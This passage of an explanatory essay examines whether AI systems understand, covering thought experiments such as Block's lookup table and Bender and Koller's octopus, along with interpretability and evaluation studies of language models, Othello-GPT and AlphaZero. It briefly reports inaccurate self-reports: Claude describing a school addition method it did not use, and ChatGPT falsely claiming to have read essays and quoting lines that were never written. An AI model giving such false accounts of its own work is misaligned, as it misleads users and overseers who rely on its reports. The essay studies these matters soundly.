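Block's machine would do as well as Aunt Bubbles herself, but he says it has "the intelligence of a juke-box", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. It is also the one machine that fits Lovelace's objection perfectly, since it produces only what somebody put in. The intelligence the judge detects seems to belong to the programmers. This supports Block's case, because under the definition he is attacking, it would belong to the machine.

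### How big the table would have to be

Suppose the judge types a single message of 100 words, choosing each word from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible messages is

$$10{,}000^{100} = (10^4)^{100} = 10^{400}$$

The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. If each atom could store one entry, the table would fill $10^{320}$ universes. Even a table for messages of only 20 words would use every atom in ours.

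Most of those messages are nonsense, but the machine needs replies to them too, because a judge may type anything. Even if the judge had only ten reasonable choices for each word, there would be $10^{100}$ possible messages of 100 words.

Block agrees that his machine is too big to exist but thinks this doesn't matter. If intelligence *means* being able to pass the test, then an unintelligent machine that passes is a contradiction, like a married bachelor, and should be impossible under any laws of physics. Block's machine is physically impossible, but its description isn't contradictory. This works as an argument about a definition. But the size of the table matters a great deal when we want to know what we can infer from an actual machine's good answers.

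### What a machine that fits in the universe must do

In 2009 the computer scientist Hector Levesque replaced the Chinese in Searle's thought experiment with arithmetic. In his version, a man who can't add sits in a room with a book. People pass him lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he has to pass back the totals. Levesque asked whether a book could let him do this without adding.

A book that gave the total for every possible list would need $(10^{10})^{20} = 10^{200}$ entries. A much smaller book could contain instructions for adding the first two numbers column by column, then adding the third number to the result, and so on. For each column the man needs to look up two digits and whether there is a 1 to carry, so a table with $10 \times 10 \times 2 = 200$ entries is enough. He would use it about 200 times for each list. But anyone who memorised that book would have learned to add.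 Levesque concludes that no book small enough to fit in the universe would let the man give the right totals without adding.

This is a problem for Searle, who assumes that a man could produce perfect Chinese by following a book, without learning any. Perhaps any book small enough to exist would contain so much of what Chinese speakers know that a man who mastered it would know it too.

The argument proves that a machine that reliably gets such sums right must do something more general than look up whole questions, but not that it understands sums. The man could follow the columns perfectly without realising that the squiggles stand for amounts, and a pocket calculator adds without understanding arithmetic in any ordinary sense. Following rules falls even further short of understanding in the case of Chinese, because knowing what the word for a hamburger means involves something outside the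 book.

It also matters who chooses the questions. A child who has memorised the answers to thirty sums will do very well on a test of those thirty. But even a table with one entry for every atom in the universe would have only a one in $10^{120}$ chance of containing a list of twenty numbers picked at random, so a few new questions are enough to rule out memorisation.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this idea in 2007 to defend the Turing test. A judge who is free to ask anything can become as sure as she likes that the machine isn't reading from a complete list, because no list that size could exist. Shieber therefore treats passing the test as a sign of intelligence only if the machine is of a feasible size. This partly concedes Block's point, because a machine's size is not part of its behaviour. But the concession is small, because the judge can know that the machine fits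 in the universe without examining its inner workings.

Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, argued in 2011 that philosophers should care how quickly the time and memory a program needs grow with the size of its task. A short program could in principle play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end. With 30 options per move and a game of 80 moves, it would have to consider about $10^{118}$ lines, which would take hardly any memory but far too much time for it ever to make a move. A program that plays well, takes up little space and answers promptly must be exploiting some regularity in the game. So even if speed isn't part of understanding, a quick answer can be evidence about how a machine arrived at it.

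The regularity might still be the wrong one. Kelvin's brass tide-predicting machine, for example, was small and quick but contained nothing about why there are tides.

### The octopus and the cable

Levesque's example is about numbers, which people can handle well on paper alone. Most words refer to things in the world, and the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that no system could learn the meanings of those words from text alone.

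In their story, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting patterns and learns to predict how one of the islanders replies to the other. One day it cuts the cable and answers in his place. This works well for small talk. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can get away with congratulating her. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with a couple of sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it can't invent anything useful.

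Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to achieve with them, but the octopus has had access only to the words.

The story combines a prediction that the octopus would be found out with a claim that it wouldn't know what the words meant. The prediction has turned out to be a poor guide to language models, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and can suggest ways to use a stick. They have the advantage of having learned from the great deal people have written about bears, while the octopus had only heard two islanders chatting.

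The claim about meaning is harder to dismiss. Suppose the islanders told each other the time of high water every day. The octopus could learn the pattern, a shift of about 50 minutes a day, and predict the next number without knowing that the numbers were times or had anything to do with the sea. Text can carry a lot of information about how the world is arranged without showing what the words refer to. But many current models also train on images, so an argument about text alone doesn't cover them. For those models, the dispute is again about the robot reply.

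### Whether a chatbot's words mean anything

A recent dispute is about whether a language model's words mean anything. If Claude prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain", it may have produced a true sentence or only marks that look like one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the second view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

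Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Suppose Sita says this because she mistakes a baseball bat in the window for the animal, though everyone else can see what it is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what she said is false, so the word "bat" must have meant what she intended. They extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous in this way. Marks on paper mean nothing by themselves, and the same marks could belong to countless possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which language she is using. The speaker's intention can be implicit, and she needn't be able to put it into words.

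Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots print is meaningful.
2. It can be meaningful only if chatbots have intentions to communicate.
3. Chatbots have no such intentions.

Some philosophers reject the third claim and regard ChatGPT as a full thinker and speaker. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first. Stone and Stojnić reject the second because they think it is false even of people.

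Their best evidence is slips of the tongue. A quiz contestant says "Rats belong to the family felidae" when she means to say "cats". She loses the point because her sentence is false. "Rats" still means rats, even though she was thinking of cats. Similarly, if a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a nurse who carries out a test at four has followed the instructions as written.

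According to Stone and Stojnić, something is a word because of the process that selected it and the history that connects it with earlier uses. A wave that happened to leave the shape "Spain" in the sand would not have written a word, because the shape would have no such history. A language model has one through the text it learned from. Stone and Stojnić compare the model to a chess program, whose moves are real chess moves even though the program has no intention of following the rules.

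This explains the slips better than the rival account does, and it can also explain Sita, because she selected the word for the animal. The two sides also disagree about how a model stores words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that a model stores "bat" as the same list of numbers for either kind of bat, so nothing inside the model could determine which one the word means. That is true only of the first step. As Stone and Stojnić explain, the network then adjusts the numbers according to the surrounding words, so "racket" near "tennis" gets different numbers from "racket" near "din".

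Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument that doesn't depend on this detail. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and print the same sentences. They conclude that the model is sensitive to the patterns and not to the meanings. But the patterns depend partly on the world. If "fire" meant water, people would stop writing that fire burns, unless "burns" changed its meaning too, in which case nearly every other word would have to change as well. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if a community writing about different things produced the same patterns as ours. Still, the example supports the octopus story's point that patterns alone don't determine what words refer to.

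In practice the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. They say that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text, as they might with an ant's trail that happened to spell out a sentence. Stone and Stojnić think this account makes it needlessly awkward to criticise chatbots. In 2025 ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading "every word" of essays it hadn't opened, and quoted lines she had never written. The natural complaint is that what it told her was false, which it could be only if it was meaningful.

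None of this decides whether a chatbot understands what it prints, and Stone and Stojnić explicitly leave aside whether Claude itself means anything by its sentence about Madrid. They describe meaning as a low bar, which a simple program that stitches together passages of other people's text could also clear. Block's machine would presumably clear it too, both on their account and on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful because it preserves what the author meant, and the machine's replies preserve what its programmers meant in the same way. Aunt Bubbles's remark about her nephew would therefore be a good English sentence, even though the machine that printed it has the intelligence of a juke-box.

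## Experiments that look for understanding in language models

Block's imaginary machine would pass any conversational test, because its programmers prepared a reply to everything a judge might type. Real language models are easier to investigate. Researchers can give them problems for which nobody has prepared an answer, check whether their answers to related questions are consistent, and examine their internal calculations as they work.

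### Correct definitions and wrong applications

If a student can say exactly what a haiku is, her teacher will usually assume that she can recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this assumption is reasonable because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so one or two questions are enough to reveal it. But a language model might misunderstand in ways that no person does, and then it could pass an exam written for people without understanding the subject. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that a Russian minister is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

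In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explains that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ends in "out", it ends the third line with "soft". When asked whether those two words rhyme, it correctly says that they don't.

To find out how common this is, the researchers had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were right 94.2 percent of the time. The models then had to judge whether something was an example of the concept, produce examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. Even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40 percent of the time at producing examples and equally often at editing them. The yes-or-no judgements were wrong about 27.5 percent of the time. The paper reports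 this as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

The models were also inconsistent. The researchers had each model write an example of a concept and then asked it, in a separate query, whether the example was a good one. GPT-4o's responses conflicted in about 32 percent of cases. In a related test, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but it rejected that answer when shown it again.

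The study's main weakness is its comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but no human score on the same tasks. Rhyming "out" with "soft" is certainly such a mistake. But someone might well define the sunk cost fallacy correctly (carrying on with something because of what one has already put into it) and still miss it in a stranger's story. Some of the test material consisted of such stories from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the researchers hired behavioural scientists to label them. Strevens's physics student, who had learned the right explanation by rote and couldn't apply it elsewhere, also shows that giving a correct definition doesn't always mean that a person understands.

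The researchers tried a stricter entrance test, in which a model had to define the concept and get several yes-or-no questions right. This helped only modestly. However, they then counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten more questions right. A person who gets each question right 90 percent of the time would get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time.

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. The study gives some evidence about later models because it included early reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself in only 1.5 percent of cases. But DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, was no better than the others at applying concepts, and failed at 52 percent of the editing tasks. So the rates are a poor guide to current models. The argument about exams doesn't depend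 on these rates, since a newer model could still fail in ways that an exam for people isn't designed to catch.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler worked out in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also makes apples fall. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them. They trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. Its predictions of the next position scored above 0.9999 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

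They then trained it a little further on a new task, stating the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had discovered gravity should need very few examples, like the learner who was already disposed to consider the right kind of rule for the lamp. This network saw 1 percent of the forces in our own solar system and predicted the rest badly.

The researchers also trained it to state the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find out what law its answers followed. For two bodies of mass $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$, the true law is

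$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was right. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, which has no physical meaning. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on separate rules of thumb for different cases instead of one general law.

The test was harder than it looks because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, and the network had almost no way to work out that mass from positions alone, even if it had learned the law of gravity. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so a heavy planet and a light one that start from the same place at the same speed follow almost exactly the same path. The comparison program that did recover Newton's law was given the masses. Still, the missing masses can't explain why three of the five formulas ignore distance, which was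 available to the network.

The researchers tested no people, but seventeenth-century astronomers are a rough comparison for the network's failure. Kepler published his first two laws in 1609 and Newton published the law of gravitation in 1687, so for most of a century the best astronomers, much like the network, could predict orbits without knowing the law behind them. We wouldn't say that Kepler understood nothing about planets. The network also had no physics texts in its training data, whereas a current language model can state Newton's law because it has seen it in thousands of texts. The experiment shows that excellent prediction doesn't guarantee a grasp of the underlying law, but it doesn't rule out that some network could find it. In 2023 another group recovered Newton's law from a network whose design already included his laws of motion.

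The same researchers ran a similar test with Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip their opponent's discs. This test avoids the problem of missing information, because the list of moves determines the board. Several kinds of network learned to predict legal moves, with an accuracy of at least about 90%. The researchers then trained them on new questions about the board. Different series of moves can lead to the same position, and a network that relies on the position should give the same answer for each. On this measure, the type of network that language models use scored 0.70 after learning the game and 0.71 without that training. When the researchers asked another network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. It had apparently learned little more about the board than it needed to predict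 moves.

### Correct answers from unintended rules

Researchers can also ask a model to state its rule along with its answer. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids transformed by a rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. The puzzles rely on 16 simple concepts, such as "above and below" or "same and different".

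The researchers gave the puzzles to three reasoning models as grids of numbers, with each number standing for a colour. At medium effort and without other tools, OpenAI's o3 solved 77 percent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 66 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 60 percent. People who saw the puzzles as pictures solved 73 percent.

The rules give a different impression, because the models used unintended ones considerably more often than people did. In one puzzle, the solver sees a row of colours, coded as numbers, and has to return the one in the middle. A person wrote exactly that rule. Claude's rule was to take the numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest. For the row 3, 5, 8, both rules give 5. For the row 8, 3, 5, the middle number is 3, but Claude's rule still gives 5. Claude's rule fitted all the examples in the puzzle and happened to produce the right answer, so a test that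 marked only answers would have given it full credit.

A model may not follow the rule it states, but Beger and colleagues found that the answer matched the rule in over 90 percent of the cases they checked. A better objection is that the people saw colours in the puzzles while the models saw digits. Digits have a numerical order that colours lack, so a rule based on that order was a reasonable guess, and a person who saw the digits might well have made it too. The unintended rules are therefore weaker evidence of a lack of understanding than they seem, though they do show that a model can score well without using the concept the test is named after.

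When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, their scores instead understated how well they grasped the rules. Without tools, all three solved fewer than 6 percent of the puzzles, and o3 reached 29 percent when it could write and run its own programs. Yet a substantial share of the rules they stated were the intended ones. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or couldn't carry out a rule they had stated correctly.

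Newer models had already closed most of the gap in scores with people by the time of this study. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had used the same puzzles and found people far ahead of GPT-4. Researchers still use the puzzles to study reasoning models, as in *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026). But a higher score alone wouldn't show that a newer model uses the intended rules, so someone needs to read what each new generation of models writes.

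### How a small network learned to add

These studies all infer what a model has learned from what it writes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out directly, by working out which calculations inside a network produce its answers. Their clearest success is with a very small network that only did addition.

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on modular addition, which starts again from zero at a fixed number, as a clock does at 12. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 − 12 = 2. They used 113 instead of 12, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. They trained the network on the answers to some of the 12,769 possible sums, without giving it a rule for addition.

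Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the model at first memorised its training examples. It soon got all of them right but, like a lookup table, did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its score on unseen sums jumped to nearly 100 percent.

The network changed its method after reaching a perfect score on its training examples because the training program also penalised large weights. Memorising the answers takes far more weights than a general method does, so the network could reduce the penalty by switching.

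The method it found treats each number as an angle. On a clock with 113 positions, the number $a$ is the fraction $a/113$ of a full turn, and turning by $a$ and then by $b$ ends at the right place for $a + b$, even if it goes past zero. The network never handles the angles themselves. It stores the cosine and sine of each and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

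It then gives every possible answer $c$ a score, which is highest when turning back by $c$ leads exactly to the start:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{113}\right)$$

The formula sums over $k$ because one circle isn't precise enough. With $k = 1$, 13, the right answer to 55 + 71, scores 1, but its neighbour 14 scores 0.998. A circle that turns 17 times as fast separates 13 from 14 easily, but it gives 33 almost the same score as 13. Adding the scores from several circles separates 13 from both, because each circle gives high scores to different wrong answers. The network used five circles. The table illustrates this with three invented speeds.

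| Possible answer | $k = 1$ | $k = 17$ | $k = 30$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.59 | −0.10 | 1.49 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 2.50 |
| 33 | 0.44 | 1.00 | −0.37 | 1.07 |

With these speeds, 20 is one of the two closest rivals (the other is 6), and it is still well behind.

Nanda and colleagues also tested when the method appeared. At many points during training, they switched off either the parts of the network that used the circles or everything else, and measured how well the remainder did. The general method formed gradually, while the score on unseen sums was still poor. The score jumped later, as the network got rid of its memorised answers, so the jump did not reflect a sudden insight.

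Beckmann and Queloz think this small network meets the main conditions that philosophers set for understanding why something is so, because it replaced many separate facts with a principle that produces them all. It does well by Wilkenfeld's standard of compression, but so did Kelvin's brass tide machine, which also added up cosines. Kelvin, however, knew the method and built it into his machine, whereas nobody gave this network its method or expected it. This shows that training can produce a general rule even when memorising would have been enough. It's less clear that a network that can only add numbers understands what it is doing.

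Larger models use circles too. When the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers a question such as "What month is eight months after June?", it turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February. Researchers had expected it to use a circle with 12 positions. The same 28 units do the adding for months, days of the week, hours and ordinary sums. We would not expect this overlap if the model had only memorised phrases about months.

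### What Claude does and what it describes

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) summarises the result. One pathway estimates the sum at around 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. In general, an estimate that is off by less than 5 is good enough, because the last digit then determines the exact answer.

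When someone asks Claude how it did the sum, it describes the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but Claude didn't use it. It presumably learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, and separately learned to add because that helped it predict the answers to sums.

Claude may still have some understanding of addition, since it got the sum right and described a valid way of doing it, but the finding undermines the use of explanations as evidence. A teacher can usually assume that a pupil who describes carrying the 1 got her answer that way. People's explanations are not entirely reliable either, but a person who has been taught to carry and is working on paper normally describes what she did.

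### Concepts, facts and principles

Studies of small networks and single sums are a narrow basis for judging whether language models understand anything. Beckmann and Queloz collected findings of this kind and used them to distinguish three varieties of understanding, each building on the one before.

A model has *conceptual understanding* when it connects different descriptions of a thing to a single internal representation. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was English text, text in another language or a photograph. The pattern became very strong only for that bridge, which suggests that it represented the Golden Gate specifically rather than bridges or famous landmarks in general. When the researchers raised the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical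 form, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that the pattern also affects what the model writes.

*State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting concepts in a way that matches the facts, such as linking Michael Jordan to basketball. The main evidence that a model can also track facts that change from moment to moment comes from the board game Othello. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. They left out every game that began with a certain opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, and the network still made legal moves in those games. They could work out from its internal activity which discs were on which squares, with errors as low as 1.7 percent. When they altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered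 board.

*Principled understanding* means having a general procedure that covers a whole class of cases, and the main example is the network that learned modular addition. Beckmann and Queloz point out that the network's method is fixed once training ends, so it can apply its principle to new sums but can't discover another one for a new kind of problem. The ConceptARC puzzles were designed to test the ability to discover new principles. Reasoning models now score well on them, though not always by finding the principle the designers intended.

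Li's experiment shows that a network trained on Othello can represent the board and use it to choose moves. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on the same game made little use of the board when they learned a different task. These findings could both be right, since a network may use the board for one task but not another. A chess player who could see the position only while choosing a move, and couldn't use it to say who was ahead, would understand the game in a very limited way.

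A sceptic could also argue that finding something inside a system doesn't show that the system understands it. Meteorologists can find jet streams in a computer model of the climate, but nobody thinks the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the board in Othello-GPT is easy to read, appears to be laid out like a real board, and affects the moves. These points make it very unlikely that the researchers imagined the board, but they don't fully answer the sceptic, because a climate model is also laid out like the real world, and altering its jet stream changes its forecast. The findings are strong evidence for a world model, but people who think understanding needs something more will still want to know whether the system can use that model for new questions.

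### Many mechanisms in one model

Claude's two pathways for adding are typical of how language models work. In their September 2026 paper, Queloz and Beckmann argue that such models contain a great many mechanisms, some general and reliable, others shallow, that all contribute to the same answer. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day. Each day's jurors, some expert and some careless, read the notes left by earlier jurors and add their own, and on the last day the jury gives one verdict. Asking whether the jury understood the case assumes that a single answer can describe a very mixed group.

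One group of researchers looked for the part of GPT-2, an early language model, that was enough by itself to do a certain task. They repeated the search 20 times, each time discouraging the use of connections they had already found. They found several small groups of connections that could each do the task, with little overlap, so none was the only mechanism. Other researchers found one mechanism that responds to an argument's logical form and another that responds to whether the argument sounds true. A model was less likely to accept "all apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than an argument about apples being fruits, although both are valid. The first mechanism correctly classified the argument as valid, but the second outweighed it. People make the same mistake, which psychologists call belief bias.

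If many mechanisms act together, a wrong answer doesn't show that the right knowledge is missing. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the turns that taxis make in Manhattan. It nearly always predicted legal turns, but its routes sometimes implied impossible streets, such as one that jumped over others, and it did much worse when the researchers forced the taxi to make detours. They concluded that it was very far from having learned the city's map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later looked inside the network and report that they found an accurate map. The network failed on unfamiliar routes because it lost track of where the taxi was on the map. Other researchers studied a model that balanced brackets, and raised its accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 percent by strengthening its reliable mechanisms. The model could already do the task, but less reliable mechanisms had outweighed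 the good ones.

A right answer is not a reliable sign of understanding either. Researchers trained GPT-2 to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It did so reliably, but partly by using the actors' names, because some actors appeared mostly in one kind of review.

On the other hand, finding a shallow method doesn't show that a model lacks understanding. The estimate of "around 92" is rough, but together with the last digit it gives the exact answer. Queloz and Beckmann therefore propose that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case when its answer comes from mechanisms that match the structure of the subject, respond correctly to that case, and control the output. They separate the *depth* of understanding, which is how accurate and general those mechanisms are, from its *hold*, which is how reliably they control the output. The mechanisms behind GPT-4o's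 account of rhyme may have had some depth but a poor hold on the poem it was writing.

This is a more useful description than Mancoridis's image of a façade with nothing behind it, since GPT-4o could recognise that its words didn't rhyme. But by this definition, a pocket calculator would also understand what it is doing when it adds, because its circuits match the structure of addition and always control the result. Queloz and Beckmann are interested in when people should trust a model's answers, and we can trust a calculator completely without thinking that it understands anything. Most of the evidence also comes from small or old models, although Queloz and Beckmann argue that larger models tend to generalise better.

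They accept that human brains also do many things at once, but reply that in people the abilities to do, explain and correct something usually go together, so it makes sense to treat each person as a unit. That seems right for simple arithmetic, but less so for skills such as riding a bicycle, which many people can do well but struggle to explain. Models and people probably differ here in degree, but the difference is large enough to make exams designed for people unreliable for models.

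### What tests and inspection can each show

Only a test can show how well an ability works where people will rely on it. An accurate map inside the taxi network doesn't help a passenger if the network loses track of its position on the map. Tests can cover thousands of cases, while researchers who trace a model's internal workings usually study one answer at a time. Tests can also cover a whole system, such as a model together with a notebook and a proof checker. They allow a direct comparison with people, whose brains nobody can examine in such detail, and they work on models whose developers keep the weights secret.

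Inspecting a model's internal workings can show why it gave an answer. Anthropic's researchers described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain below the ribs, and had it suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested disturbed vision, which doctors ask about when they suspect preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The answer alone couldn't show whether Claude had reached it through the diagnosis or only because the words often occur together. The description hadn't mentioned preeclampsia, but the researchers found that Claude had activated a representation of it while producing the answer. When they suppressed that representation, Claude suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which fitted the other diagnosis it had represented.

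Inspecting a model can also help a developer decide how to fix failures that can look identical from outside. If the model lacks the necessary knowledge, it probably needs more basic training. If it has the knowledge but something else outweighs it, a smaller adjustment may be enough, or the model may just need more room to write out its reasoning.

But inspection is much better at finding a mechanism than at ruling one out. Researchers can't conclude from an idle mechanism that the model is guessing, because another part may be doing the same job, as in GPT-2. Tracing an answer is also only approximate, because researchers usually do it by training a second network to imitate the first in a form that people can read. They have to set aside whatever the imitation misses as unexplained error.

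The film reviews show how inspection and testing can work together. Testing GPT-2 on thousands more ordinary reviews would have produced the same good score, because the actors' names would still have predicted the right answer. Inspection showed the researchers that the network paid attention to the names, so they knew what to change. When they replaced an actor's name with one that usually appeared in the opposite kind of review, the verdict often flipped.

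## Whether people can understand what a machine has discovered

Researchers who look inside a network usually search for things people already know about, such as the squares of an Othello board. It is harder to find an idea that people don't have yet, and harder still to teach it to them. When a machine discovers something, the people who already had the result, those who can check it and those who understand it may be different groups, and there may be nobody who understands it.

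### Looking for ideas that chess players lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. For any position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. The researchers represented a concept as a set of weights, one for each number, so that the weighted sum measures how strongly the concept is present.

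To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. If $z^+$ is the list of numbers at some point in the preferred line, and $z^-$ is the list at the same point in a rejected line, they wanted weights $v$ such that

$$v \cdot z^+ \ge v \cdot z^-$$

at every step, where $v \cdot z$ is the weighted total. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality. They also favoured solutions in which most of the weights were zero, to leave out anything irrelevant.

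Suppose a layer had only three units. Over two moves, their values are (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 4, 2) in the preferred line, and (2, 6, 0) and then (4, 4, 1) in the rejected line. Only the third value is higher in the preferred line both times, so a weight on that unit alone picks out what the plan increases. The real layers had up to 16,384 units, and the program had no labels for what any of them represented.

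The researchers used positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. If an idea determines the best move in such a position, AlphaZero probably learned it late in training, so it is unlikely to be elementary.

Many of the concepts the researchers found were already familiar or applied to only one position, so they used two filters. For the first, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating a given concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this training worked better than training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

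The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activity produced by AlphaZero's games than from that produced by the grandmasters'. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

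The novelty filter compares games rather than what players know, so it may count an idea as new when a grandmaster knows it but has hardly ever had a chance to use it. The two sets of games also overlapped a great deal. At one late layer of the network, the human games varied in 7,857 independent ways, only 5 percent fewer than AlphaZero's 8,269.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, different from the other players', in three stages, each with four puzzles per concept. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new ones. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described a concept in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

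In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to attack a knight, and brought it back to that square after Black had pushed a pawn to drive it away. The two positions then differ only in where that pawn stands. But the pawn's move weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6. If the pawn had not moved, the sacrifice would lose. Someone who sees this knows where to put the bishop and also understands why the detour matters.

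| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 percent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, but going from 6 of 16 (37.5 percent) to 7 of 15 (46.7 percent) is a gain of about 9 points.

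It is hard to say how much of this was luck. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would be at least 8 rises in 10 changes about 5 percent of the time. Schut and colleagues report stronger evidence, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error must be at least 0.3 for any whole-puzzle changes that fit their counts.

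The study also had no comparison group that solved a second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The players may have learned only to expect strange answers, and so looked harder for strange moves. The researchers mention this possibility, though they think players this strong look for unusual ideas anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

Four players are too few to estimate how well grandmasters in general would learn, and the study did not test whether these four remembered the ideas or won more games. But the players' gains and comments make it likely that at least one of them learned a new concept. If so, people can learn at least some of what AlphaZero found and they had missed. The researchers kept only the ideas that another network could learn from examples, so the study can't show that people could learn all of AlphaZero's ideas.

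It is less clear how well the grandmasters understood what they had learned. Picking the right move in a new position is close to what Strevens calls grasp. On Hills's account, they would also have to explain the idea, and even the researchers struggled to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common. One player called a plan useful but "not natural". He could follow its moves and explain the purpose of some, so he was doing much more than copying them.

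### Checking a proof and understanding it

In mathematics, people can check an answer much more thoroughly than the grandmasters could. Checking a proof can also be far easier than finding it. If there are 20 possible moves at each step of a proof, there are about $10^{65}$ ways to take 50 steps, but someone given the proof only needs to check 50 steps.

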